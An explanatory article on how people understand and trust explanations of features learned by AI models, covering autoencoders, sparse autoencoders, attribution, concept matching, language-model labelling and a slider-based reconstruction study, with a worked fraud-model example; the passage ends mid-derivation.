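# How people understand and trust explanations of the features AI models learn

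## Learned features and what it means to understand one

Most modern AI models learn which properties of their input to compute during training, rather than from a list written by programmers. A bank's fraud model, for example, turns each payment into a few hundred numbers and calculates a fraud score from them. One number might rise when a customer pays someone for the first time. Another might rise for a combination of late hours, round amounts and foreign currency that bankers have no word for. Neither number is labeled, but someone at the bank still has to decide whether to act on the score.

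Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that many systems need no explanation. People don't usually ask for one from software that sorts post by postal code or helps aircraft avoid collisions, either because mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly. Explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. They may be unable to list every situation in which it could fail, or their idea of fairness may be too abstract to turn into code. Someone then has to look at how the model reaches its answers, which means looking at the numbers inside it.

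A model computes a list of numbers for each input, called the input's *representation* or *embedding*. A *latent feature* is one learned quantity in that representation. It can be a dimension, meaning a single entry of the list, or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of several entries. A feature's *activation* is its value on a particular input. For example, if a feature is 0.8 times the first entry plus 0.6 times the second, its activation is 2.2 for a payment whose first two entries are 2 and 1. An *attribute*, or *concept*, is a property that people already have a word for, such as "new payee". A latent feature may track an attribute closely, loosely or not at all.

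### Autoencoders and entangled features

An autoencoder is a network that learns a representation by compressing its inputs and rebuilding them. An encoder E turns an input x into a short list of numbers, the code z = E(x), and a decoder D turns the code back into an approximate copy, D(z). Training adjusts both halves to minimise the squared error, summed over all training inputs:

‖x − D(E(x))‖²

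The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between each entry of the original and the matching entry of the copy. A drawing of one shape on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers, and its code might have five.

Five numbers are enough to encode each drawing if the drawings differ only in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. A reader would like each number to represent one of these factors. But as Charte, Charte and colleagues (2020) explain in *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning*, the basic objective depends only on how accurately the drawings are copied. A code in which every number mixes size, rotation and position does just as well, provided the decoder can unmix them.

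Features that mix factors in this way are *entangled*. An old shower with a hot tap and a cold tap has the same fault, because each tap changes both temperature and flow. Anyone who wants warmer water at the same flow has to turn both. A mixer with one control for temperature and another for flow is *disentangled*.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the *variational autoencoder*, which adds noise and a penalty. Its encoder outputs two numbers for each entry of the code, a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the entry itself is a random draw from the bell curve that they define. With squared error as the measure of a good copy, the loss becomes

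‖x − D(z)‖² + β · ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty measures how far each bell curve lies from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. It is zero if the encoder produces the standard curve for every input, in which case the entry carries no information about the input. Every entry that does carry information adds to the loss.

This should make features more readable. A plain autoencoder can leave its codes in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The penalty pushes the bell curves together until they overlap, so a draw for one input may land where another input's code could have been. This mix-up causes the least error when the two inputs look alike, so training places similar inputs side by side. Changing one entry slightly should then change the picture gradually.

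In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) add a hypothesis about why the factors might also separate. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place adds far more error than drawing it slightly too large, so position needs a more precise code than size. The encoder can set precision only entry by entry, so it is most efficient to keep position and size in different entries.

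That is a reason for hope, and no more. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone cannot distinguish a disentangled code from an entangled one. Two dimensions are enough to see the idea. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent draws from standard bell curves, where z₁ sets a shape's size and z₂ its position, and define

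u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u and v are also independent draws from standard bell curves. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, but changing u alone now changes both size and position. The theorem covers any number of dimensions above one and any smooth distribution with independent factors. It does not rule out methods that add a further assumption, as the argument from entry-by-entry precision does. That assumption still has to fit the data, which is awkward to check. The usual scores for disentanglement compare a code with the true factors behind the data, and Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that these factors are generally unavailable for real datasets.

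### Features with several meanings

A feature can also be hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Similarly, if a phone gives the same short buzz for a text message, a low battery and a calendar reminder, its owner cannot tell from a buzz which one caused it.

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its output is one entry of the representation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, that is active on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that they share. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe another in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web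 requests and Korean text. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), single-meaning neurons can be in the same layer as polysemantic ones, so a reader who understands one neuron can't assume that its neighbour is as simple.

A common hypothesis is that the cause is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and each feature is a direction spread over many neurons. With more directions than neurons, the features interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as most features are inactive on most inputs.

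Bricken and colleagues show that a neuron with several meanings can lower a model's loss even without superposition. Their example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right word. If the neuron fires only for A, one word is possible a quarter of the time and three are possible otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two words are always possible and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

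A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to undo the mixing afterwards. Its input x is the list of activations at one layer of a model that already exists. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the code c and the copy x̂ are

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, M and b are learned, and each f is a row of M, which makes it a direction in the space of activations. Training minimises

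‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

where α sets how heavily activity counts. The second term grows with the total activity in the code, so the cheapest solution rebuilds each x from a handful of directions. The code is usually longer than the input, which reverses the ordinary arrangement. Bricken and colleagues gave a layer of 512 neurons codes of up to 131,072 features.

If a model's activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a large set, a search for sparse sums should recover those directions, and each should have one meaning. But Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models consist of such features in some basic sense or whether the features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a single number that would show whether a sparse autoencoder had worked, and found none that satisfied them. The autoencoder only approximately reconstructs the model's activations, so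 a label that fits a sparse feature perfectly can still miss part of what the original model computes.

### From the feature to a decision

An explanation of a feature can be a set of example inputs, a slider, a short label or a paragraph. It is part of a chain that runs from the feature to the explanation, then to the reader's belief and finally to the reader's decision. Any of these links can fail, and it helps to have a separate word for success at each one.

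*Faithfulness*, which some studies call correctness, is how accurately the explanation of a feature reflects what the model computes. For example, the bank's analysts might label a feature "new payee" when it is actually active on payments from a new phone. That label is unfaithful, even though it looks right on most examples because customers with new phones often set up new payees too.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies, it will not match the model on some inputs, so the practical question is whether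 it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

*Comprehension* concerns the link from explanation to belief. It is what a reader can do with the explanation, such as predict when the feature will be active. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes correctness, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the user. Either can be high while the other is low. The weights that compute a sparse feature describe exactly how its activation arises from the layer, but readers learn nothing from a list of 512 weights. An analyst at the bank understands the label "new payee" immediately, but it leads the analyst to predict wrongly when a customer pays an old payee from a new phone. A test that only counts wrong predictions cannot show whether the label was wrong or the reader misunderstood it.

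*Trust* is a person's stated belief that they can depend on a system or an explanation. People can trust a label without understanding it well enough to predict anything from it. *Reliance* is how far a person's decisions follow the system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and describes how the two can differ. A person may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway, like an analyst with 300 alerts to clear in a morning.

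*Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its output when it is right. A person who accepts everything from an accurate system will usually decide well, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance because the person is not distinguishing correct advice from incorrect.

An explanation can also help people make good decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words in a text when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. In a more troubling example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false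 account of the model's reasons. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the result of such accounts an illusion of understanding. Specialists can be misled too, and the same paper cites two research teams whose explanations of one model both appeared valid but contradicted each other.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test an explanation, according to who takes part and what they do. In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts carry out all or part of a real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanation at hand, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include a comparison with explanations that people write for one another. This kind of test covers every step from the explanation to the decision, but it is slow and expensive, and a poor result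 does not by itself show which step failed.

*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do, so studies can include more participants at lower cost. In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual version, they identify what would have to change in the input to change the output. Participants may also pick the better of two explanations, though by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument this measures plausibility.

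In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, the researcher computes a score that stands in for quality, such as how sparse a model is, without involving people. Disentanglement scores and most measures of faithfulness are examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or score, though they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Baer and colleagues observe that most machine learning research relies on computed scores, under the largely untested assumption that people will understand a more correct explanation better.

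## Ways of turning a learned feature into an explanation

Researchers explain learned features in four main ways. They show inputs that activate the feature or outputs that change with it, calculate how much each part of the input contributes to its activation, look for a named attribute that matches it, or have a language model write a label for it. These methods can produce quite different descriptions of the same feature.

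Suppose that a feature in the bank's fraud model follows a simple rule. A new payee gives it an activation of 3. If the payee is new, a payment at night adds 4 and a large sum adds 1. Separately, a payment from a new phone adds 2. The analysts don't know the rule. They have eight payments, the feature's activation on each, and a record of three attributes:

| Payment | Activation | Night | New payee | Large sum |
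|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 7 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 3 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | 2 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | 0 | no | no | no |

Payment 5 came from a new phone, but the bank's record has no column for that.

### Examples and traversals

The simplest method is to sort the inputs in a dataset by the feature's activation and show the top few. Images take one more step, because a feature has a separate activation for each patch. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the usual approach of averaging the activations over each image and keeping the images with the highest averages. The researcher can also black out the inactive patches or overlay a heatmap to show viewers where to look.

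The three bank payments that activated the feature most strongly all went to new payees at night. An analyst who saw only these would probably conclude that the feature detects night payments to new payees. But payment 4 went out during the day, and payment 5 did not involve a new payee. A list of top examples leaves out weak activations, so it misses any second meaning that activates the feature only weakly.

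A strong second meaning can also stay hidden if the dataset contains few examples of it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports such a case in the language model BERT. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a concept related to song titles, or perhaps a particular sentence structure. In 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the top sentences for the same neuron had nothing to do with song titles. Many other neurons behaved similarly. The paper recommends repeating such experiments on several datasets.

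Another difficulty is that properties often occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The feature might represent the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or that the bird is flying.

A *traversal* can help to separate these. The researcher changes one feature in small steps, decodes each version and looks at how the output changes. An autoencoder comes with a decoder, but a classifier does not, so Gu and colleagues use a separate network that turns an image model's patch representations back into pictures. If h is the representation of a patch, z the feature's activation there and w the feature's direction, the altered representation is

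h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and values above 1 exaggerate it. For the tail feature, larger values turned the feathers bright white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

To compare kinds of evidence, Gu and colleagues gave a language model an explanation of a feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. On a dataset of bird photographs, with features from the image model DINOv3, the language model was right 62.8% of the time with a written description and 66.3% with the top images. Adding images with low activations to the top images raised accuracy to 73.0%, and adding traversals as well raised it only to 74.8%. Traversals improved accuracy over high and low examples alone in seven of eight pairings of dataset and image model.

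These scores measure how much a language model can infer from the evidence, and people may infer less. The traversals are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues altered a patch feature, its activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so a picture may show a change in something other than the intended feature. A traversal also shows what a decoder produces from a feature, which may differ from what activates the feature. If the bank's model had a decoder, turning the feature up might produce a large night payment to a new payee, but the analysts would still have to find out which of those three properties mattered.

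### Attribution to input fields

Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributes to the feature. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, treat each entry of an image's representation as an output and calculate how much it would change if each pixel changed slightly. This produces one map of the image per entry. Representations often have hundreds of entries, which makes too many maps for a person to study, so Bertolini and colleagues merge them. A plain average can hide a pixel that raises one entry and lowers another, because the two effects cancel, so they also try the average size of the effects and their variance. A merged map shows which parts of an image matter to the representation as a whole, but it no longer explains any single feature.

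The *Shapley value* measures what a field contributes when it is present compared with when it is absent. It comes from game theory, where, as *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) explains, it divides a team's earnings among the players. Here the players are input fields and the earnings are the feature's activation. The value of field j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

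where M is the number of fields, S runs over every set of fields that does not contain j, |S| is the number of fields in S, and v(S) is the activation when the model has only the fields in S. The weights make the sum an average over all the orders in which the fields could arrive. *Extracting an Informative Latent Representation of High-Dimensional Galaxy Spectra* (2023) uses the formula to work out how an autoencoder's encoder responds to different parts of the light from a galaxy.

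A model usually cannot run with a field missing, so the analysts need substitute values. For payment 1, they might use the values from payment 8, which went to an old payee by day for a small sum. The three fields can be added in six orders. The new payee raises the activation by 3 if it is added first (two orders), 7 if it is added after only the hour, 4 if after only the sum, and 8 if it is added last (two orders). The average is 33/6, or 5.5. The same calculation gives 2 for the hour and 0.5 for the sum, and the three averages add up to the activation of 8.

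This describes the feature better than the top three payments did, since it puts most of the weight on the payee. But it does not show that the hour matters only when the payee is new, because the formula splits their joint effect of 4 equally between them. The result also depends on the stand-in values. If the analysts take them from payment 6, which was also made at night, the hour gets 0 and the payee 7.5.

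The number of sets doubles with each additional field, so researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026) does this for a two-dimensional map of network traffic, in which each flow of data between devices has 98 recorded fields. It draws random sets of fields and fills in the remaining fields from background data. In traffic from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with requests, a destination port used for looking up internet names pushed points to the right (0.32) and the number of packets pushed them to the left (−0.28). The paper reasonably describes the horizontal axis as separating protocols, but the top four fields differ between types of traffic, and some, such as packet counts, are not protocols.

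An attribution is also hard to understand if the reader doesn't know what the inputs mean. *CLAIRE* (2026), which applies Shapley values to an autoencoder for factory data, reports that fields 13, 5 and 4 had the most influence on one latent dimension. An engineer who doesn't know what those fields measure learns little from this.

All of these methods need a function that accepts altered inputs, and some representations don't have one. Scientists often draw maps of their data with t-SNE, which arranges all the points together so that similar inputs end up close to one another. It returns coordinates but no formula that connects an input to its place. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, get around this by training a second network, or student, to imitate the map. Their encoder g learns to reproduce the coordinates zᵢ of the n inputs xᵢ by minimising

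(1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖²

They can then apply attribution to g. One method they use is *integrated gradients*, which moves an input gradually from a baseline x⁰ to its actual value x. The contribution of field j to coordinate l is

(xⱼ − xⱼ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂gₗ/∂xⱼ dt, with the derivative taken at x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)

In words, it is the average sensitivity of the coordinate to the field along the way, multiplied by the distance that the field moved.

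Jung and colleagues tested the method on a map of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels. They compared its attributions with those of a neural network trained to recognize the digits. The average correlation was 0.377, compared with about zero for two earlier methods. On a map of immune cells from a cancer study, the genes with the highest attributions included known markers for B cells and natural killer cells, even though the natural killer cells did not form a distinct region.

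These results make the attributions plausible, but they don't show that t-SNE relied on the same pixels or genes. A network that classifies digits shows which pixels distinguish them, but t-SNE may have used different pixels to place them. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the student may reproduce the coordinates while using the inputs differently, and that there are generally no true attributions to compare it with. The method does give some warning that attributions may be unreliable. In a map of mouse brain cells, a version of the student that also reconstructs its inputs reconstructed them poorly for astrocytes, a type of support cell, and the top ten genes for these cells included no consistent markers.

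### Matching features to named attributes

Attribution describes a feature using input fields, which may not be the terms people think in. If people have already annotated the inputs with attributes, a researcher can search for the attribute that best matches the feature. The search produces a name and a score for the match.

One common score is F₁, which treats the feature as either active or inactive. *Precision* is the share of the active cases that have the attribute, *recall* is the share of cases with the attribute in which the feature is active, and

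F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The bank's feature is active on five payments, including all four that went to new payees. Precision is therefore 0.8, recall is 1 and F₁ is 0.89.

Correlation also depends on how strong the activations are. Each attribute here divides the payments into two groups of four, so the correlation is the difference between the groups' mean activations divided by twice the standard deviation of all eight activations. That standard deviation is 3.39, so the correlation for "new payee" is (6.5 − 0.5)/(2 × 3.39), or 0.88.

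*Mutual information* measures how much the attribute reveals about whether the feature is active. With a for the feature's state (active or not) and b for the attribute's (present or not), it is

Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

with the sum over all four combinations. A score of zero means that the attribute reveals nothing.

| Attribute | F₁ | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
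| Night | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| New payee | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Large sum | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

"New payee" matches best on every measure, so the analysts would give the feature that name. The name would leave out the effect of the hour, and the analysts would probably dismiss payment 5 as noise. Matching could not suggest "new phone" because it can only choose from the attributes on the list, which doesn't include it.

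A *linear probe* works in the opposite direction. It learns a weighted sum of the whole representation that predicts an attribute, which shows whether the information is present anywhere in the representation. *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations* (2023) looks for where the information is by training a model to predict a property of a voice from the embedding of a recording, then using Shapley values to see which entries the prediction depends on. For a single feature, a probe amounts to a threshold. In the bank example, a threshold of 2.5 separates new payees from old ones perfectly but doesn't reveal the feature's second meaning.

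A feature can also score high on an attribute because that attribute tends to occur with another one. "Night" has an F₁ of 0.67 mainly because three of the four night payments went to new payees. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) therefore add a second test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They first match the features of sparse autoencoders to attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds, and to objects in everyday scenes. Since an attribute may be spread over several features, they also match it to groups of up to three. Each feature added to a group has to cover cases that the earlier ones missed, and the attribute counts as present if any feature in the group is active.

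Groups matched better than single features throughout. The any-of-these rule suits an attribute that has been split into cases, such as new payees at home and new payees abroad. It suits Klotz and colleagues' example less well. In that example, one feature for stripes and another for bellies together represent a striped belly, but the group would also be active on a striped wing.

They then test the matches on pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. An image-editing model changes, for instance, a bird's breast from plain to spotted while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. For the everyday scenes it removes one kind of object. Klotz and colleagues check the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their score is

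Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, with active counting as 1 and inactive as 0, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute that it removes. If every feature responds correctly, Δ_add is 1 and Δ_rem is −1, so the score is 2. When an edit only removes an object, Δ_add is set to zero and the highest score is 1.

The analysts could do the same with payment 1. If they change only the payee to an old one, the activation falls from 8 to 0. If they change only the hour to midday, it falls to 4, so the feature is still active. "New payee" therefore passes the test and "night" fails, although the hour affects how strongly the feature responds.

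Klotz and colleagues found that better matches with attributes did not always come with better scores on edited pairs. In one type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each image, the match with bird attributes generally improved as the number of available features grew to 2,048, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders for birds, better matches went with better scores on the pairs. For everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Larger autoencoders also offer more chances for accidental matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Even the best matches were well below those of linear probes on the original embeddings, so the autoencoders had recovered only part of the attribute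 information as separate features.

### Labels written by a language model

Matching requires a list of attributes and annotated inputs, but a language model can propose a name without either. This approach began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). One model reads pieces of text together with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Bills and colleagues, at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly when GPT-4 used them to predict activations, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI noted that no short label can describe a neuron with many unrelated meanings, and that a label based on examples describes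 a correlation, which may not hold on unfamiliar text.

Current practice applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that runs as follows:

1. **Collect.** The researcher runs the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
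2. **Prompt.** A second language model receives 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed.
3. **Label.** The second model writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, on average 15% of the features at each layer were not active anywhere in the 10 million tokens, so they were not labelled.

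The choice of passages has a large effect on the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top examples often produces concise, specific labels that fail to describe the rest of the feature's activity. Sampling evenly from strong to weak activations can produce a label too broad to mean much. At the bank, a language model given payments 1, 2 and 3 might write "night payments to new payees", while one given payments 1, 3, 4 and 5 might write "unusual payments". Sampling methods vary. *FADE* (2025) takes its examples from the 1,000 strongest activations, only 0.001% of its dataset. *DECODE* (2026) divides the activations into four bands by strength, takes five examples from each and generates three labels independently, so that a user can see whether the labels agree.

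Overly broad labels are a persistent problem, partly because examples that activate a feature don't show what fails to activate it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a feature from the work of Bills and colleagues that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every such case, so its recall is high, but it also covers many sentences in which the feature is inactive.

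Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. These near misses are much better than random sentences at showing that a label is too broad. For the label "unusual payments", a near miss would be a very large night payment to an old payee, which is unusual but would leave the bank's feature inactive. Ma and colleagues also write labels in separate components, so that a feature can have more than one meaning, and refine them through a branching series of revisions. The bank's label might then read "payments to new payees, especially at night; payments from a new phone". The second part would still depend on the pipeline finding payment 5 and on the language model having data on which phone the customer used.

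*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of inaccurate explanations. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse features, described one feature as being about web development instructions, but new texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature responds to code in Dart, a programming language. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

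Such failures may be common. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a report on the widely used labelling program Delphi, found fault with 38% of the labels for the first 50 features of one autoencoder. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were false, and some were accurate but unreadable. Others described the text before a feature's activation when the feature was really about what the model would write next. The sample was small, and the people judging the labels were looking for faults to fix. But Paulo and colleagues also describe the last kind of failure. One of their features makes a model write words associated with reputation, yet has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. A pipeline that shows only activating passages is likely to miss this effect.

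A newer program by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposes several labels for a feature, designs tests to tell them apart and revises them based on the results. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses labels as brief aids to reading its results, not as definitive names. That seems wise, because van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the choice of text, examples, labelling model and wording together affected label scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

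## Testing understanding with sliders that control the features

Ross and colleagues let people change the features themselves, rather than showing them traversals prepared in advance, and measured how well they could reproduce a given target.

Their *interactive reconstruction* task starts with two codes, z and z′, drawn at random. A decoder g turns them into a starting output x = g(z) and a target x′ = g(z′). The participant sees both, along with one unlabelled slider for each entry of z, and moves the sliders until

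d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between the outputs and ε is a threshold. The screen shows the agreement as a percentage, which changes as the sliders move. After 30 seconds of active effort on a question (45 in a later experiment), the participant may skip it.

Someone who knows that one slider sets size and another sets rotation should reach the target quickly. Ross and colleagues also expected people to learn what the sliders meant by using them, as long as the sliders controlled something meaningful. They recorded the share of questions each person completed, the time per question and the total distance the sliders moved. They also added up the squared difference between the person's output and the target over the whole attempt, so staying far from the target for a long time produced a high error. Participants rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

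### Results on artificial data and handwritten digits

The first experiment used two artificial datasets with known factors. dSprites contains drawings of single shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. Sinelines contains curves of 64 points, each a straight line plus a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

One dataset's factors are a line's slope and height and a wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. Ross and colleagues gave each dataset three decoders, each with five sliders. One decoder came from a plain autoencoder, one came from a variational autoencoder, and the third was a "ground-truth" model whose sliders are the true factors. The outputs had to agree by 90%.

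They divided 90 crowd workers among two datasets and three tasks, so only 15 people did the reconstruction task on each dataset. Each person answered five questions with each decoder. The table also gives the DCI disentanglement score, which is 1 when each entry of the code carries information about only one factor.

| Dataset | Decoder | DCI score | Completion | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
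| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

Completion rates rise with the disentanglement score on both datasets. But the two variational autoencoders have the same score, and people found the dSprites one almost as hard as a plain autoencoder and the Sinelines one about as easy as the ground truth. Think-aloud sessions with three students suggest why. On dSprites, two of the sliders moved the shape diagonally, which confused the student using them. On Sinelines, one slider controlled the slope and another the height, so only the wave was hard to work out. A single score doesn't show which factors are still mixed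 or how much harder the mixing makes the task.

Six decoders are also too few to establish that DCI predicts human performance, and other scores can be badly wrong. An older score uses pairs of pictures that share one factor, which a classifier has to identify from the differences between the two codes. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) describes a code that ignores rotation and still scores 100%, because the classifier can answer "rotation" whenever all the other factors differ. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports almost perfect scores on the same measure for models that, judged by eye, had generally learned only two of the five factors well. A review, *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), found that the scores do not correlate well with one another.

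A test with people is most useful where the true factors are unknown, so Ross and colleagues ran a second experiment on handwritten digits, with 105 crowd workers, 15 for each of seven decoders. The required agreement was 75%. With five-entry codes, average completion was 0.38 for the plain autoencoder, 0.40 for the variational autoencoder and 0.51 for InfoGAN, a different kind of image generator that also aims at disentangled features. It was 0.62 for a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between the entries. The best result, 0.73, came from a version of that model with a separate control for choosing the digit. This version was trained with digit labels, so part of its advantage came from an attribute people had already named.

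With ten-entry codes, the average score was 0.35 for the plain autoencoder and 0.71 for the model with the digit control. These averages exclude participants who failed all seven questions, which left 42% of participants for the autoencoder and 88% for the other model. If the excluded participants counted as zeros, the averages would be about 0.15 and 0.62, so the published gap is probably too small.

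Ten students did the digit task while thinking aloud and could type a label beside each slider. Among the five who used five-entry codes, no slider of the plain autoencoder received more than one label. For one slider of the model with the digit control, all five students wrote a label about rotation or skew.

### Why a quiz about single features failed

For comparison, Ross and colleagues also tried a quiz that resembles earlier tests of interpretability. Participants saw an output and had to say whether one hidden entry of its code was low, medium or high. The screen also showed either example outputs for each level or traversals as a guide. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

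On Sinelines, with example outputs, people were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the ground truth. On dSprites, the figures were 61% and 75%. Neither difference was significant after correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests, so the quiz did not distinguish an entangled code from a disentangled one. People's confidence in their answers also hardly differed between decoders.

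In the think-aloud sessions, participants matched pictures without forming any idea of the feature. One started by making hypotheses about what each entry meant, then found them irrelevant to the answers. Matching was easy with the plain autoencoder on Sinelines because its "high" examples often looked much alike, as did its "low" ones. It was hard with the ground-truth model because a wave with a phase near 0 looks almost the same as one with a phase near 2π. The "low" and "high" examples were therefore nearly identical, and a participant could know exactly what phase is and still get the question wrong.

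Layout also affected accuracy. People did badly on horizontal position when the frames of a traversal ran from left to right, since the shape moved in the same direction as the frames. They were almost perfect on vertical position.

### What trial and error can achieve

People can also do the reconstruction task without understanding the features, by moving one slider until the agreement percentage stops rising and then moving on to the next. Several students resorted to this with the plain autoencoder. One found it less tiring than trying to understand the sliders, and thought it would be possible to hold a conversation while doing it.

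This strategy works better on a disentangled code, which makes the completion rates harder to interpret. Suppose that a shape's size is off by a and its position by b, and that the mismatch is a² + 9b². With one slider for each factor, a person who watches only the mismatch can set each slider once and be finished. Now suppose that the sliders instead control the sum and the difference of size and position, each divided by √2. If u and v are the sliders' distances from their correct settings, the mismatch is

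5u² + 5v² − 8uv

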